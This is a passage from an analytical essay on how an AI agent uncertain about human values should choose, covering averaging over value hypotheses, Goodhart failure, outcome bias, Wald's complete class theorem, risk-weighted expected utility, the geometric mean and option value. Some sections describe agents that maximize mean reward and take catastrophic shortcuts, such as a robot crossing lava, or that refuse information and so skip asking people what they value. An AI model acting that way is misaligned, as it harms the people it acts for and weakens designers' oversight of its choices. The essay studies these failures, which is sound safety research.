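A defender of averaging can say that the −50 already reflects how terrible the outcome is. The agent took it into account and found that the other nine cases were worth the risk, so objecting again because the outcome is a catastrophe counts its badness twice.

Armstrong comes close to this reply in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He argues that anyone who sees a problem with the average should work out how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then include that amount in the utilities. If −50 seems too terrible to risk, perhaps the true figure is −70, in which case action A has a mean of only 2 and the agent picks B.

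The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the same method to an example from Mark Machina. A mother can give a treat to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben, or toss a coin to decide, and she prefers the coin. If all that counts is who gets the treat, no utilities can justify her preference, because the coin's expected utility is halfway between the other two. The solution is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ben gets the treat after a fair draw" can be worth more than "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him". In the same way, someone who dislikes risk can treat having taken an avoidable risk as part of the outcome. Subtracting 2 points for this under every hypothesis would lower A's mean utility to 2, and the agent would choose B.

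The textbook acknowledges that this flexibility has drawbacks. If outcomes can include anything a person cares about, the instruction to maximize expected utility doesn't by itself rule out any pattern of behaviour. Allowing such outcomes also undermines the standard way to measure utilities, which asks people to compare outcomes with lotteries. For example, "Ben gets the treat without any element of chance" can't be a prize in a lottery. So if the choice between A and B depends on whether the worst outcome is −50 or −70, it may be hard to find out which figure is right.

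The reply works against someone who accepts the utilities but still says the agent chose badly. But someone who expected a correct prior to prevent catastrophes can still point out that A ends in one a tenth of the time.

### Overlapping hypotheses

Action A is only possible because the same outcome scores highly under nine hypotheses and is a disaster under the tenth. Demski doubts that real cases would be so extreme, because hypotheses with substantial probability must all fit the same evidence about people. They should therefore agree on a lot, and it should be hard for an action to do terribly under one of them while doing well under the rest.

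The agent cannot lose much if every hypothesis is close to the true utility function. Suppose each hypothesis assigns every action a utility within d of its true utility. Each action's mean utility is then also within d of its true utility. The agent can overrate its chosen action by at most d and underrate the best one by at most d, so the chosen action is at most 2d worse than the best one.

But the evidence mostly shows agreement about familiar situations. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who tests a robot on grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and avoids grass, and never thinks of lava. Reward functions that penalize lava, ignore it or reward it would all have led to the same behaviour in her tests, so the tests can't show which one she wanted.

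*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that maximizing expected reward over a posterior on reward functions is the same as planning with the mean reward function. If crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its mean value is 0, and a robot that can gain 4 points by taking a shortcut through the lava will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their robot to avoid lava, but they combined the posterior with risk-averse planning, so their experiments don't show that maximizing expected reward would have been enough.

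Demski expects a powerful search to turn up many cases like the lava. The comparatively few familiar plans have similar utilities under all the hypotheses, but the utilities of unfamiliar plans vary much more. There are so many unfamiliar plans that some will probably have a very high mean utility. One of these may be terrible under a few hypotheses that have too little weight to keep it from being chosen.

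A commenter answered that the agent would notice the disagreement and ask people what they want. In the ten-hypothesis example, an agent that could find out whether the tenth hypothesis is true would choose B if it is and A if it isn't, for an average utility of 9.3. Asking is therefore worth up to 5.3 to the agent, more than the mean utility of A. Demski agreed that uncertainty would lead the agent to investigate, but only up to a point. The agent won't give up unlimited utility for information, and it may be left with hypotheses that it can't gather evidence to distinguish. It will then maximize average utility across those hypotheses.

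### Steep losses

Armstrong objected that the threshold of one half assumes utility is roughly linear in resources. If the true utility function falls steeply when people lose something vital, an agent that knows this will take care to protect it.

Even gently diminishing returns can lead the agent to pursue both goals. If the paperclip and staple utilities grow with the square root of the metal used, an agent that puts 51% probability on paperclips uses 52% of the metal for paperclips and 48% for staples, where before it made no staples at all. With 90% on paperclips, it still uses about 1% for staples, which is enough for 11% of the maximum utility if staples turn out to be what matters. Armstrong's robot also keeps returning to both squares if each extra turn in the same square is worth slightly less than the one before.

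The budget example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, with 5 known quantities and 100 that matter among 1,000 unknown ones, goes further. Suppose that an outcome is as good as the average of the 105 quantities that matter. An unknown quantity has one chance in ten of mattering, so it gets a tenth of the weight of a known one. With square-root returns, the best plan raises each quantity in proportion to its weight. If the known quantities reach s, the others reach s/10, and the total cost is

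5s² + 1,000(s/10)² = 15s² = 1,000

This makes s about 8.2, so the unknown quantities reach about 0.82, not far below the value of about 1 they would reach with an even spread.

Armstrong then made some of the unknown quantities "stiff", so that reaching the same level takes 40 times the investment. The table compares three plans, first without stiff quantities and then with 40 of them.

| What the agent maximizes | Expected average | Lowest that matters | Expected average, 40 stiff | Lowest that matters, 40 stiff |
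|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five known quantities | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The expected average | 1.17 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| The expected lowest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Without stiff quantities, an agent that maximizes the average protects everything fairly well, because the first bit of effort put into any quantity achieves a lot. When 40 quantities are stiff, the same agent leaves those 40 at 0.02. There is a 99% chance that people care about at least one of them, so this plan is almost worthless if the outcome depends on the lowest quantity people care about. An agent that knows the outcome depends on the lowest one raises every quantity to 0.62.

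The cautious agent in this example is certain that the lowest quantity counts and unsure only which quantities to include. A steep loss under just one hypothesis may have little effect, as the −50 did in the ten-hypothesis example. Armstrong also recommends rescaling the hypotheses so that none dominates the average just because its numbers are large, which limits how steep a loss can be. On a scale from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 can lower an action's mean utility by at most 0.1, however terrible the action is. An action that does 0.12 better than the alternative under each of the other nine hypotheses will still have the higher mean utility.

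In Armstrong's 2021 model, every hypothesis includes steep losses, yet the agent still risks some of them. A quantity such as the existence of conscious minds may be necessary, meaning that all ordinary value disappears if it falls below zero. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are necessary, but the agent can't tell which. Giving up one candidate then carries a 10% chance of losing all ordinary value, and the agent will accept that chance if ordinary value would otherwise rise by more than about 11%. Armstrong thinks the agent is right to accept such trades, since protecting every candidate whatever the sacrifice could lose far more value.

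The agent is much more careful with quantities such as suffering, because in this model their disutility grows exponentially as they get worse. If the probability that such a quantity matters drops from certainty to one in ten, the agent will let it get only about 2.3 units worse for the same expected disutility, since e^2.3 is about 10.

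## Should the agent be judged by expected value or by the outcome?

In the ten-hypothesis example, the agent takes the action with the highest mean utility and one time in ten ends up at −50. The agent chose well ex ante, given the information it had, but in that one case its choice was worse ex post by 53, because the cautious action would have yielded 3. Moral philosophers have long argued over these two standards, often using examples about doctors.

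### Jackson's drug case

The best-known example comes from Frank Jackson, who adapted it from Donald Regan. Holly Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, discusses a version by Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B is certain to cure him partially. Drug A would cure him completely and drug C would kill him, but her evidence doesn't favour either as the cure.

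| Option | Possible results | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill should clearly give drug B, even though she knows it isn't the best option. To have any chance of the best result, she would have to guess between A and C, with an even chance of killing her patient.

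One response distinguishes two senses of "ought". Jill objectively ought to give drug A, which is best given all the facts, and subjectively ought to give drug B, which is best given her information. Only the subjective "ought" can guide her. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best option. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) points out that Moore's suggestion doesn't help in a similar case about trapped miners, where the sensible choice has no chance of being the best.

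The factory official was in Jill's position before the first sale. Tiny shoes were best if customers wanted quantity, and sturdy shoes were best if they wanted quality. The mixture was therefore certain not to be best, but it had the highest mean utility. Bykvist (2018) defends similar choices when the uncertainty is about morality itself, arguing in *Some critical comments on Zimmerman's ignorance and moral obligation* that even a conscientious agent can rationally choose an option that is guaranteed to be morally wrong.

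Information can mean what the agent believes or what its evidence supports. Kiesewetter, in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, counts Jackson among those who go by beliefs and Zimmerman among those who go by evidence. Beliefs and evidence agree if the agent has the right prior and likelihood and calculates exactly, but the difference matters when the prior is wrong. If an official is certain for no good reason that customers want quantity, making tiny shoes is right given the official's beliefs but not given the evidence. An ex ante defence of the agent therefore has to appeal to the evidence, because otherwise any agent could excuse any disaster by citing its own prior.

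Zimmerman goes further, arguing that Jill's obligation is to maximize expected value, where the expectation can also cover uncertainty about values. He reasons that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong, and that a conscientious Jill would give drug B, so giving drug B can't be wrong.

Holly Smith replies that the same reasoning would refute Zimmerman's own standard. Her example is Harry, a doctor who can leave a patient's tremor alone or try one of two treatments. Harry can't estimate the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that leaving the tremor alone doesn't maximize expected value. The worst possible result is −30 without treatment, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. Harry might conscientiously leave the tremor alone, knowing that this is wrong by the standard of expected value. Smith concludes that the argument can't show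 that any one standard is the only correct one. An agent that can't work out its mean utilities is in a similar position to Harry.

Someone who judges the choice by its outcome can still excuse the agent. According to *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman separates obligation from blame, so a person can do wrong without being blameworthy. We could likewise say that the agent reasoned faultlessly but chose wrongly. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't give the agent a different way to choose.

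### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out tend to rate it by its result, even if the result reveals nothing about what the decision maker knew, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time.

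*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The few participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96). Most participants thought outcomes should count, so for many of them judging by results may be a considered view rather than a mistake.

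Judging by results can reward the worse decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined that a classmate was betting on their behalf. The classmate chose a deck, drew a card, and won $20 for both of them if it was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. The classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the known one. Switching made sense if the first card was black, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but not if it was red. When both cards were red, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. When both were black, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

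### What a catastrophe is evidence of

Outcomes are sometimes worth taking into account. Baron and Hershey say that if all we know about a decision is that it ended in disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. Outcomes can also improve our estimates for similar decisions in future. Suppose that every proportion of red cards in a large deck is equally likely. Drawing one red card then raises the expected proportion from 1/2 to 2/3. But if we already know that half the cards are red, and we put each card back, drawing a red one doesn't change our estimate for the next draw.

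When the agent's action leads to −50, the outcome reveals which value hypothesis is true, because only the tenth hypothesis gives that result. It says much less about whether one tenth was the right probability for that hypothesis. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's prior is badly wrong, in which case bets like this one end in catastrophe half the time. After one catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives

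(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36

The observer should become much more suspicious but still think that the prior was probably right. Smaller errors in the prior are harder to detect. If the alternative is that such bets fail 20% of the time instead of 10%, one catastrophe only doubles the odds that the prior is wrong. If the true rate is 20%, it would take nearly 70 similar bets, on average, to raise those odds by a factor of 20. The observer won't get a record that long if the agent's first catastrophe is irreversible.

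A catastrophe is strong evidence against the agent's prior if the agent called it practically impossible, but only weak evidence if the agent called it unlikely. Suppose the agent had given the catastrophe a chance of one in a million, and the observer's alternative had given it one in a hundred. A single catastrophe would then raise the observer's probability that the prior was wrong from 10% to 99.9%.

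### Risk under each truth

Statisticians have their own version of the two standards. They usually work with losses instead of utilities, so that lower numbers are better. The risk function of a decision rule d gives its expected loss under each hypothesis u, holding that hypothesis fixed and averaging over the evidence e that might turn up:

R(d, u) = Σ P(e | u) L(d(e), u)

Here L(d(e), u) is the loss from taking action d(e) when u is true. The Bayes risk is the average of the risk function over the prior:

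r(d) = Σ P(u) R(d, u)

Suppose the official makes sturdy shoes after selling a sturdy pair and tiny shoes after selling a flimsy pair, and the loss is 10 minus utility. If customers want quality, the sale misleads the official 20% of the time, with a loss of 10 each time, so the risk, or expected loss, is 2. If they want quantity, the sale misleads the official equally often, with a loss of 8, so the risk is 1.6. With equal prior probabilities, the Bayes risk is 1.8.

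Maximizing mean utility under a prior is the same as minimizing the Bayes risk, but it doesn't keep the risk low under every hypothesis. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of statistics course notes, gives an example about getting to work in which the two hypotheses are rain and sun, with a 90% chance of sun. There is no evidence to average over, so the risk under each hypothesis is the loss.

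| Way to work | Risk if it rains | Risk if it is sunny | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Public transit | 5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Bike | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stay home | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The bike has by far the lowest Bayes risk, although it is the worst way to travel in the rain. Even if cycling in the rain had a loss of 22, nearly as high as staying home, the bike's Bayes risk would rise only to 2.2, still lower than transit's. People who object to averaging over value hypotheses are judging by the "rain" column, while those who defend it are judging by the last column.

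### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, seems to favour the defenders. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Staying home is inadmissible, because the car is better in any weather. The theorem covers problems with finitely many hypotheses, actions and possible observations, where the agent may also choose at random. In these problems, a rule is admissible if and only if it minimizes the Bayes risk for some prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability (Rougier, 2015, *Statistical Decision Theory*).

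One direction is easy to prove. If a rule has the lowest Bayes risk, no other rule can be at least as good under every hypothesis and better under one, because such a rule would have an even lower Bayes risk.

For the other direction, we can plot each way of getting to work as a point, with its loss in sun on one axis and its loss in rain on the other. Random choices between them fill the area between the points. The admissible choices lie along the lower-left edge, which runs from the bike through transit to the car. At any point on this edge, a straight line can touch the area without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the prior. The line through the bike and transit corresponds to a 60% chance of sun, where both have a Bayes risk of 3.2. Above 60% the bike is best, between 40% and 60% transit is, and below 40% the car is.

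In *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) prefers the complete class theorem to other arguments for Bayesian decision theory because it appeals directly to consequences. An agent whose rule doesn't fit any prior gives up utility under some hypothesis without gaining any under another.

But the theorem only guarantees that some prior fits each admissible rule, and that prior may not be correct or even one the agent believes. Someone who is 90% sure of sun and still takes the car is following an admissible rule, with an expected loss of 4.8 instead of 0.8. Admissibility also doesn't prevent catastrophes. In the ten-hypothesis example, a third action with utility 11 under one hypothesis and −50 under the other nine would be admissible, because neither of the other actions matches it under that one hypothesis, but its mean utility would be −43.9.

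Rougier also warns against concluding that any admissible rule is better than any inadmissible one. A commuter who tosses a coin to choose between the bike and the car has an expected loss of 5.5 in rain and 2.5 in sun. Transit has a lower loss in both, so the coin toss is inadmissible. The bike is admissible, but in rain it has a higher loss than the coin toss.

The theorem doesn't help us choose a common scale for the value hypotheses either. If we multiply the losses under one hypothesis by ten, the same rules remain admissible, but each now fits a different prior. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't require the hypotheses to be possible states of the world. They could equally be people with different preferences, and the "prior" would then be the weight each person gets in a group decision.

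### Whose expectation counts

Expected utility depends on whose probabilities are used, and the agent and its designers may not share them. But suppose the designers give each value hypothesis the same probability as the agent, expect the same results from each action, use the same utilities and accept expected utility as their standard. They will then rank the actions in the same order as the agent. Before the outcome is known, they must approve the choice that may end at −50, because they would have made it themselves.

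They can object only if they differ from the agent in one of these respects. A small difference in beliefs would be enough. If they gave the tenth hypothesis a probability of 12% instead of 10%, the risky action would have a mean utility of 2.8, and they would prefer the cautious one, at 3. They might instead use a utility scale on which the disaster counts for more, or reject expected utility because they are averse to risk.

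Differences in information are the easiest to fix. If the designers know something that bears on the choice, they can tell the agent. If the agent has seen evidence that they haven't, its choice may look wrong to them. But if they share its prior and likelihood, they will approve of its decision rule in advance, and they would approve of the choice if they saw the same evidence. Their regret after a catastrophe also comes from information that nobody had when the agent chose, namely that the tenth hypothesis is true.

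Designers may also disagree among themselves. Demski describes a result by Andrew Critch about a group whose members differ in both beliefs and utility functions. Suppose they want a joint policy such that no alternative would raise one member's expected utility, by that member's own beliefs, without lowering another's. The policy must then give each member a weight and update the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, so that members who predicted the evidence well gain influence. Everyone can approve of this beforehand because they all expect their own predictions to do well, but some of them will end up with very little influence.

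A correct prior doesn't guarantee the designers' approval. If the tenth hypothesis is true in a tenth of such cases, the agent is right to take the risk by the standard of expected utility, but designers who think the hypothesis has a 12% probability will still object. Conversely, an agent that shares its designers' mistaken beliefs will have their full approval but may do badly even on average.

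### The claim under each standard

A correct prior rules out Goodhart failure if the agent is judged ex ante, by expected value, and the other conditions of the proofs hold. It can't guarantee a good outcome in a particular case, because it correctly describes how often each hypothesis is true but doesn't identify which one is true in that case.

The claim is false by the ex post standard, as the ten-hypothesis example shows. Improving the prior can't make such catastrophes rarer, because the prior is already correct. To make them rarer, the agent would need more information or a decision rule that gives up some expected utility for safety.

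The ex ante standard is better for judging a choice, since an agent can't base its choice on an outcome it doesn't know. Designers who use this standard can consider each action's probability of catastrophe as well as its expected value.

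## Does expected utility suit a single irreversible choice?

A common defence of expected utility, that someone who makes the same favourable bet many times is very likely to come out ahead, doesn't cover a choice that nobody can repeat. Suppose a bet doubles your stake with probability 0.51 and loses all of it with probability 0.49, so its expected value is 1.02 times the stake. If you place 10,000 separate bets of $1, you have about a 98% chance of making a profit. If you instead stake everything you have ten times in a row, the probability that you have anything left is only 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The expected value is still 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times what you started with, because you have 1,024 times as much if you win all ten bets.

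The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, about a version of this bet. According to the essay *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?*, Bankman-Fried would accept a 49% chance of destroying the Earth for a 51% chance of creating a second, fully populated Earth.

### The long-run argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* traces the long-run argument to the laws of large numbers. If an agent repeats a gamble with mean μ in independent trials, its average result becomes increasingly likely to be close to μ. An agent that always takes the gamble with the higher mean is therefore almost certain to end up with the higher total.

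In the ten-hypothesis example, action A yields 10 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth, while action B always yields 3. Over 1,000 independent choices, A would have about a 96% chance of producing the higher total. But if −50 is an irreversible catastrophe, the agent won't get 1,000 choices. Its chance of choosing A even 100 times without a catastrophe is about one in 38,000.

Uncertainty about values doesn't provide independent trials either, because the value hypothesis that is true today will still be true tomorrow. An agent that chose A 100 times without learning how good the results were would end up with either 1,000 or −5,000, at the same nine-to-one odds as in a single choice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On expected utility, part 1* about a bet on distant digits of pi. If you guess the digits wrong, you lose every time you repeat the bet.

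Carlsmith also imagines an agent that only ever makes one choice. The long-run argument doesn't apply to this agent, so anyone who thinks it should maximize expected utility needs another argument.

### The argument from axioms

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms will act as if it maximizes the expectation of some utility function. The axioms are:

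- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in its ranking, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: its preference between X and Y stays the same if we mix each of them with the same chance of Z.

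The main idea of the proof applies to the choice between A and B, where the best possible outcome is 10 and the worst is −50. By continuity, getting 3 for certain is exactly as good as some lottery between these two outcomes. On the scale used here, that lottery has an 88.3% chance of the best outcome, because 3 is 53/60 of the way from −50 to 10. Action A gives a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, so it is better than B.

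In a larger problem, independence allows us to replace every outcome with its equivalent lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Each action then becomes a single probability of getting the best outcome, which is the action's expected utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The proof does not require the agent to choose more than once.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using an axiom called the sure-thing principle. It says that if two acts have the same result whenever an event doesn't happen, a preference between them should depend only on their results when it does. Savage's theorem also needs a very rich set of acts, which critics find implausible because it must include an act that produces "total bliss for everyone" in every possible state of the world, even states in which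 a meteor wipes out humanity.

Like the complete class theorem, these theorems leave a lot open. They imply that a consistent agent maximizes the expectation of some utility function, but they don't determine which one. An agent that prefers B to A can also satisfy all four axioms, if it values getting 3 for certain as much as a 95% chance of the best outcome. The axioms therefore support averaging the utilities in a value hypothesis only if those numbers already reflect how the designers would trade one outcome for a chance of another.

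### Why accept a likely loss?

Carlsmith's main example is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives on average but will probably save nobody. *On expected utility, part 2* defends choosing the gamble in three ways.

One way is to build up the small probability from larger ones. Suppose that, for any number of people, you are indifferent between saving them and tossing a coin that will save either twice as many or nobody. You should then be indifferent between saving one person and tossing seven coins, where 128 people survive if all seven land heads and nobody survives otherwise. The seven tosses give less than a 1% chance of saving far fewer than 1,000 people, so the original gamble must be better than saving one person.

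Another is to change which outcome each person survives in. Suppose the 1,000 people survive if you draw ball 1 from an urn of 100. It shouldn't matter whether Bob survives on ball 1 or ball 2, since the two are equally likely. By moving people one at a time, you can end up with ten survivors on every ball, which means saving ten people for certain.

Carlsmith also asks what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the certain option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of survival. The gamble gives each a 1% chance, so they should all prefer it.

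These arguments work well because lives come in equal, separate units, as Carlsmith acknowledges. They support the bet on the Earth less well. That bet would lower the chance of survival for everyone now alive from 100% to 51%, and the people who would benefit don't exist yet. The coin argument does apply if a second Earth is worth as much as the first, but it also leads to staking everything ten times in a row. Carlsmith accepts that, if utilities have no upper limit, this reasoning ends in fanaticism, where an agent gives up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.

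An upper limit on the world's value would stop the sequence early. If the best possible world is 100 times as good as the present one, nobody can offer to double its value more than six times in a row.

### Caution about resources

Expected utility theory can explain why many people would refuse to stake all their money on the 51% bet. Each extra unit of money is worth less to someone who already has a lot. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli described a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He pointed out that a poor person may sensibly sell it for 9,000 ducats, while a rich person may sensibly buy it at that price.

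If utility is the square root of wealth, for example, staking everything on the 51% bet has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, times the utility of keeping the money. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above about 71%. But if the bet doubles utility itself, the utilities already reflect any risk aversion, and an expected-utility maximizer takes the bet.

The curvature of a utility function can't explain all the caution people show. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth implies that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh with each $210 of wealth, so further gains soon add almost no utility.

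### Risk-weighted expected utility

Two people may prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't enjoy a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but dislikes the risk of getting none. Expected utility theory has to describe both as caring less about the second cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), uses this example to motivate theories that treat attitudes to risk separately from how much a person values each outcome.

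The best known is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. Arrange the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

REU = u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n

The function r(p) is the weight the agent gives to a benefit it has probability p of receiving. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-avoidant, and a benefit with a 50% chance gets only a quarter of its full weight.

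In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) applies the formula to a choice between taking a dull but stable job with a utility of 4 and joining a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7).

| Benefit from the start-up | Chance of getting it | Contribution if r(p) = p | Contribution if r(p) = p² |
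|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The next 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| The next 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| The last 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 4.01 | 3.10 |

An expected-utility maximizer narrowly prefers to join the start-up, while the risk-avoidant person takes the stable job. With the same function, action A has a value of −50 + 0.81 × 60 = −1.4, so the agent chooses B. Even a much milder aversion to risk, r(p) = p^1.2, would change the choice.

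Agents of this kind violate the sure-thing principle, as do many people when offered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Both choices involve a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which is drawn. The first is between $1 million whichever ticket is drawn and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. Most people take the certain million. The second choice is the same, except that both options pay nothing on tickets 12 to 100. Most people then prefer the gamble, although the change affects both options equally. Buchak regards these preferences as rational, because someone can reasonably care more about the worse cases.

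Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. One way is to count regret, or the risk itself, as part of the outcome. This has the same drawbacks as in the example of the mother who prefers to toss a coin.

### Dynamic consistency

The most common objection to dropping the sure-thing principle is that an agent's plans will conflict with its later choices. For example, suppose a risk-avoidant agent with r(p) = p² must choose between A and B, but this time there is a 90% chance that the outcome will be 10 whichever it chooses.

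If the agent has to choose now, A gives 10 with probability 0.99 and −50 otherwise, for a risk-weighted value of 8.81. B guarantees 3 and gives 10 with probability 0.9, for a value of 8.67, so the agent chooses A. But suppose someone will first tell the agent whether its choice matters. If it does matter, the agent faces the original comparison and takes B, so its prospects are worth only 8.67. It would therefore refuse the information, and would even give up 0.1 in every outcome to avoid hearing it, which leaves 8.71. Yet it could have had 8.81 by listening and then taking A anyway. An expected-utility maximizer prefers A in both situations, so it has no reason to give up anything to avoid the information.

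A defender can reply that the agent should make a plan and stick to it. But when the agent has to choose, it prefers B, so sticking to the plan means acting against its own preference. Buchak argues that none of these objections shows that only expected-utility maximizers are rational.

Schwarz argues in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that if the agent cares about how it reached an outcome, then "10 after a safe choice" and "10 after a gamble" are different outcomes, and the sequence of choices may not be possible as described. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, which avoids this problem. If maximizing expected utility is right for that agent, it is plausibly the simplest rule that could be right for everyone.

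The objection matters a great deal for an agent that can ask people what they value before it acts, because an agent that sometimes accepts a loss to avoid information may decide not to ask. It doesn't apply to an agent that makes one choice without warning or any chance to learn.

### Acting for other people

Even if people may choose their own attitude to risk, an artificial agent usually takes risks on someone else's behalf. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would save the one person, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

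A designer who programs 100 such centres faces a different choice. If the cases are independent, always taking the risk saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%, so refusing the risk looks unreasonable. An agent that acts for individual users should therefore sometimes be risk-averse, as they are, while one that acts for designers or regulators, who control many choices at once, should be risk-neutral.

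In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson examines a more general version of this argument. In this version, almost every decision is one of a long sequence, so theories that allow risk aversion may agree with risk-neutral ones in nearly all practical cases.

Neither argument applies to a single choice that affects everyone. Even a regulator has only one such case to consider. Having many copies of the agent would not help if they all relied on the same beliefs about human values, because they would tend to be right or wrong together. Thoma also discusses a principle, defended by Buchak, that when you choose for people whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. An agent that followed this principle would probably choose B.

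### The geometric mean

Another proposal changes how the agent averages. The geometric mean multiplies the possible utilities together, after raising each to the power of its probability:

G = u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × … × uₙ^pₙ

Staking everything on the 51% bet has a geometric mean of 2^0.51 × 0^0.49, which is zero, so an agent that maximizes the geometric mean refuses the bet. It would also refuse if the chance of losing everything were one in a million.

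The geometric mean describes what usually happens when gains and losses multiply. In an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The ordinary mean is 1.05, so after 100 tosses your expected wealth is about 130 times what you started with. The geometric mean is about 0.95, so your typical wealth after 100 tosses is about half a per cent of what you started with. Professional gamblers often use the Kelly criterion, which sets the size of each bet to maximize the geometric mean of wealth. For the 51% bet, the Kelly stake is 2% of your wealth each time. Ten thousand bets of this size would typically multiply your wealth by about seven.

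This is again a long-run argument, so it can't show that the geometric mean is right for one choice. Expected utility theory can give the same advice about wealth, since maximizing the geometric mean of wealth is equivalent to maximizing its expected logarithm. Taking the geometric mean of utility itself is more controversial, and *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* doesn't reach a conclusion about it.

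The rule violates the continuity axiom, because any chance of a zero outcome makes the whole lottery worth zero. If every real action carries some tiny chance of such an outcome, the agent can't rank any of them. Unlike ordinary expected utility, the rule also needs a fixed zero point. If we add 60 to all the utilities in the choice between A and B to make them positive, the geometric mean favours B, but if we add 1,050, it favours A. Value in distant galaxies would also add a constant to every utility, so an agent deciding whether to risk the Earth might first have to find out how much value exists there.

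### Option value

An expected-utility maximizer can have good reason to avoid an irreversible action even if it isn't risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage should make us more cautious about activities that cause it irreversibly. If we preserve a wilderness now, we can still develop it after learning more, but we can't undo the development. Economists call the value of being able to use what we learn later option value or quasi-option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

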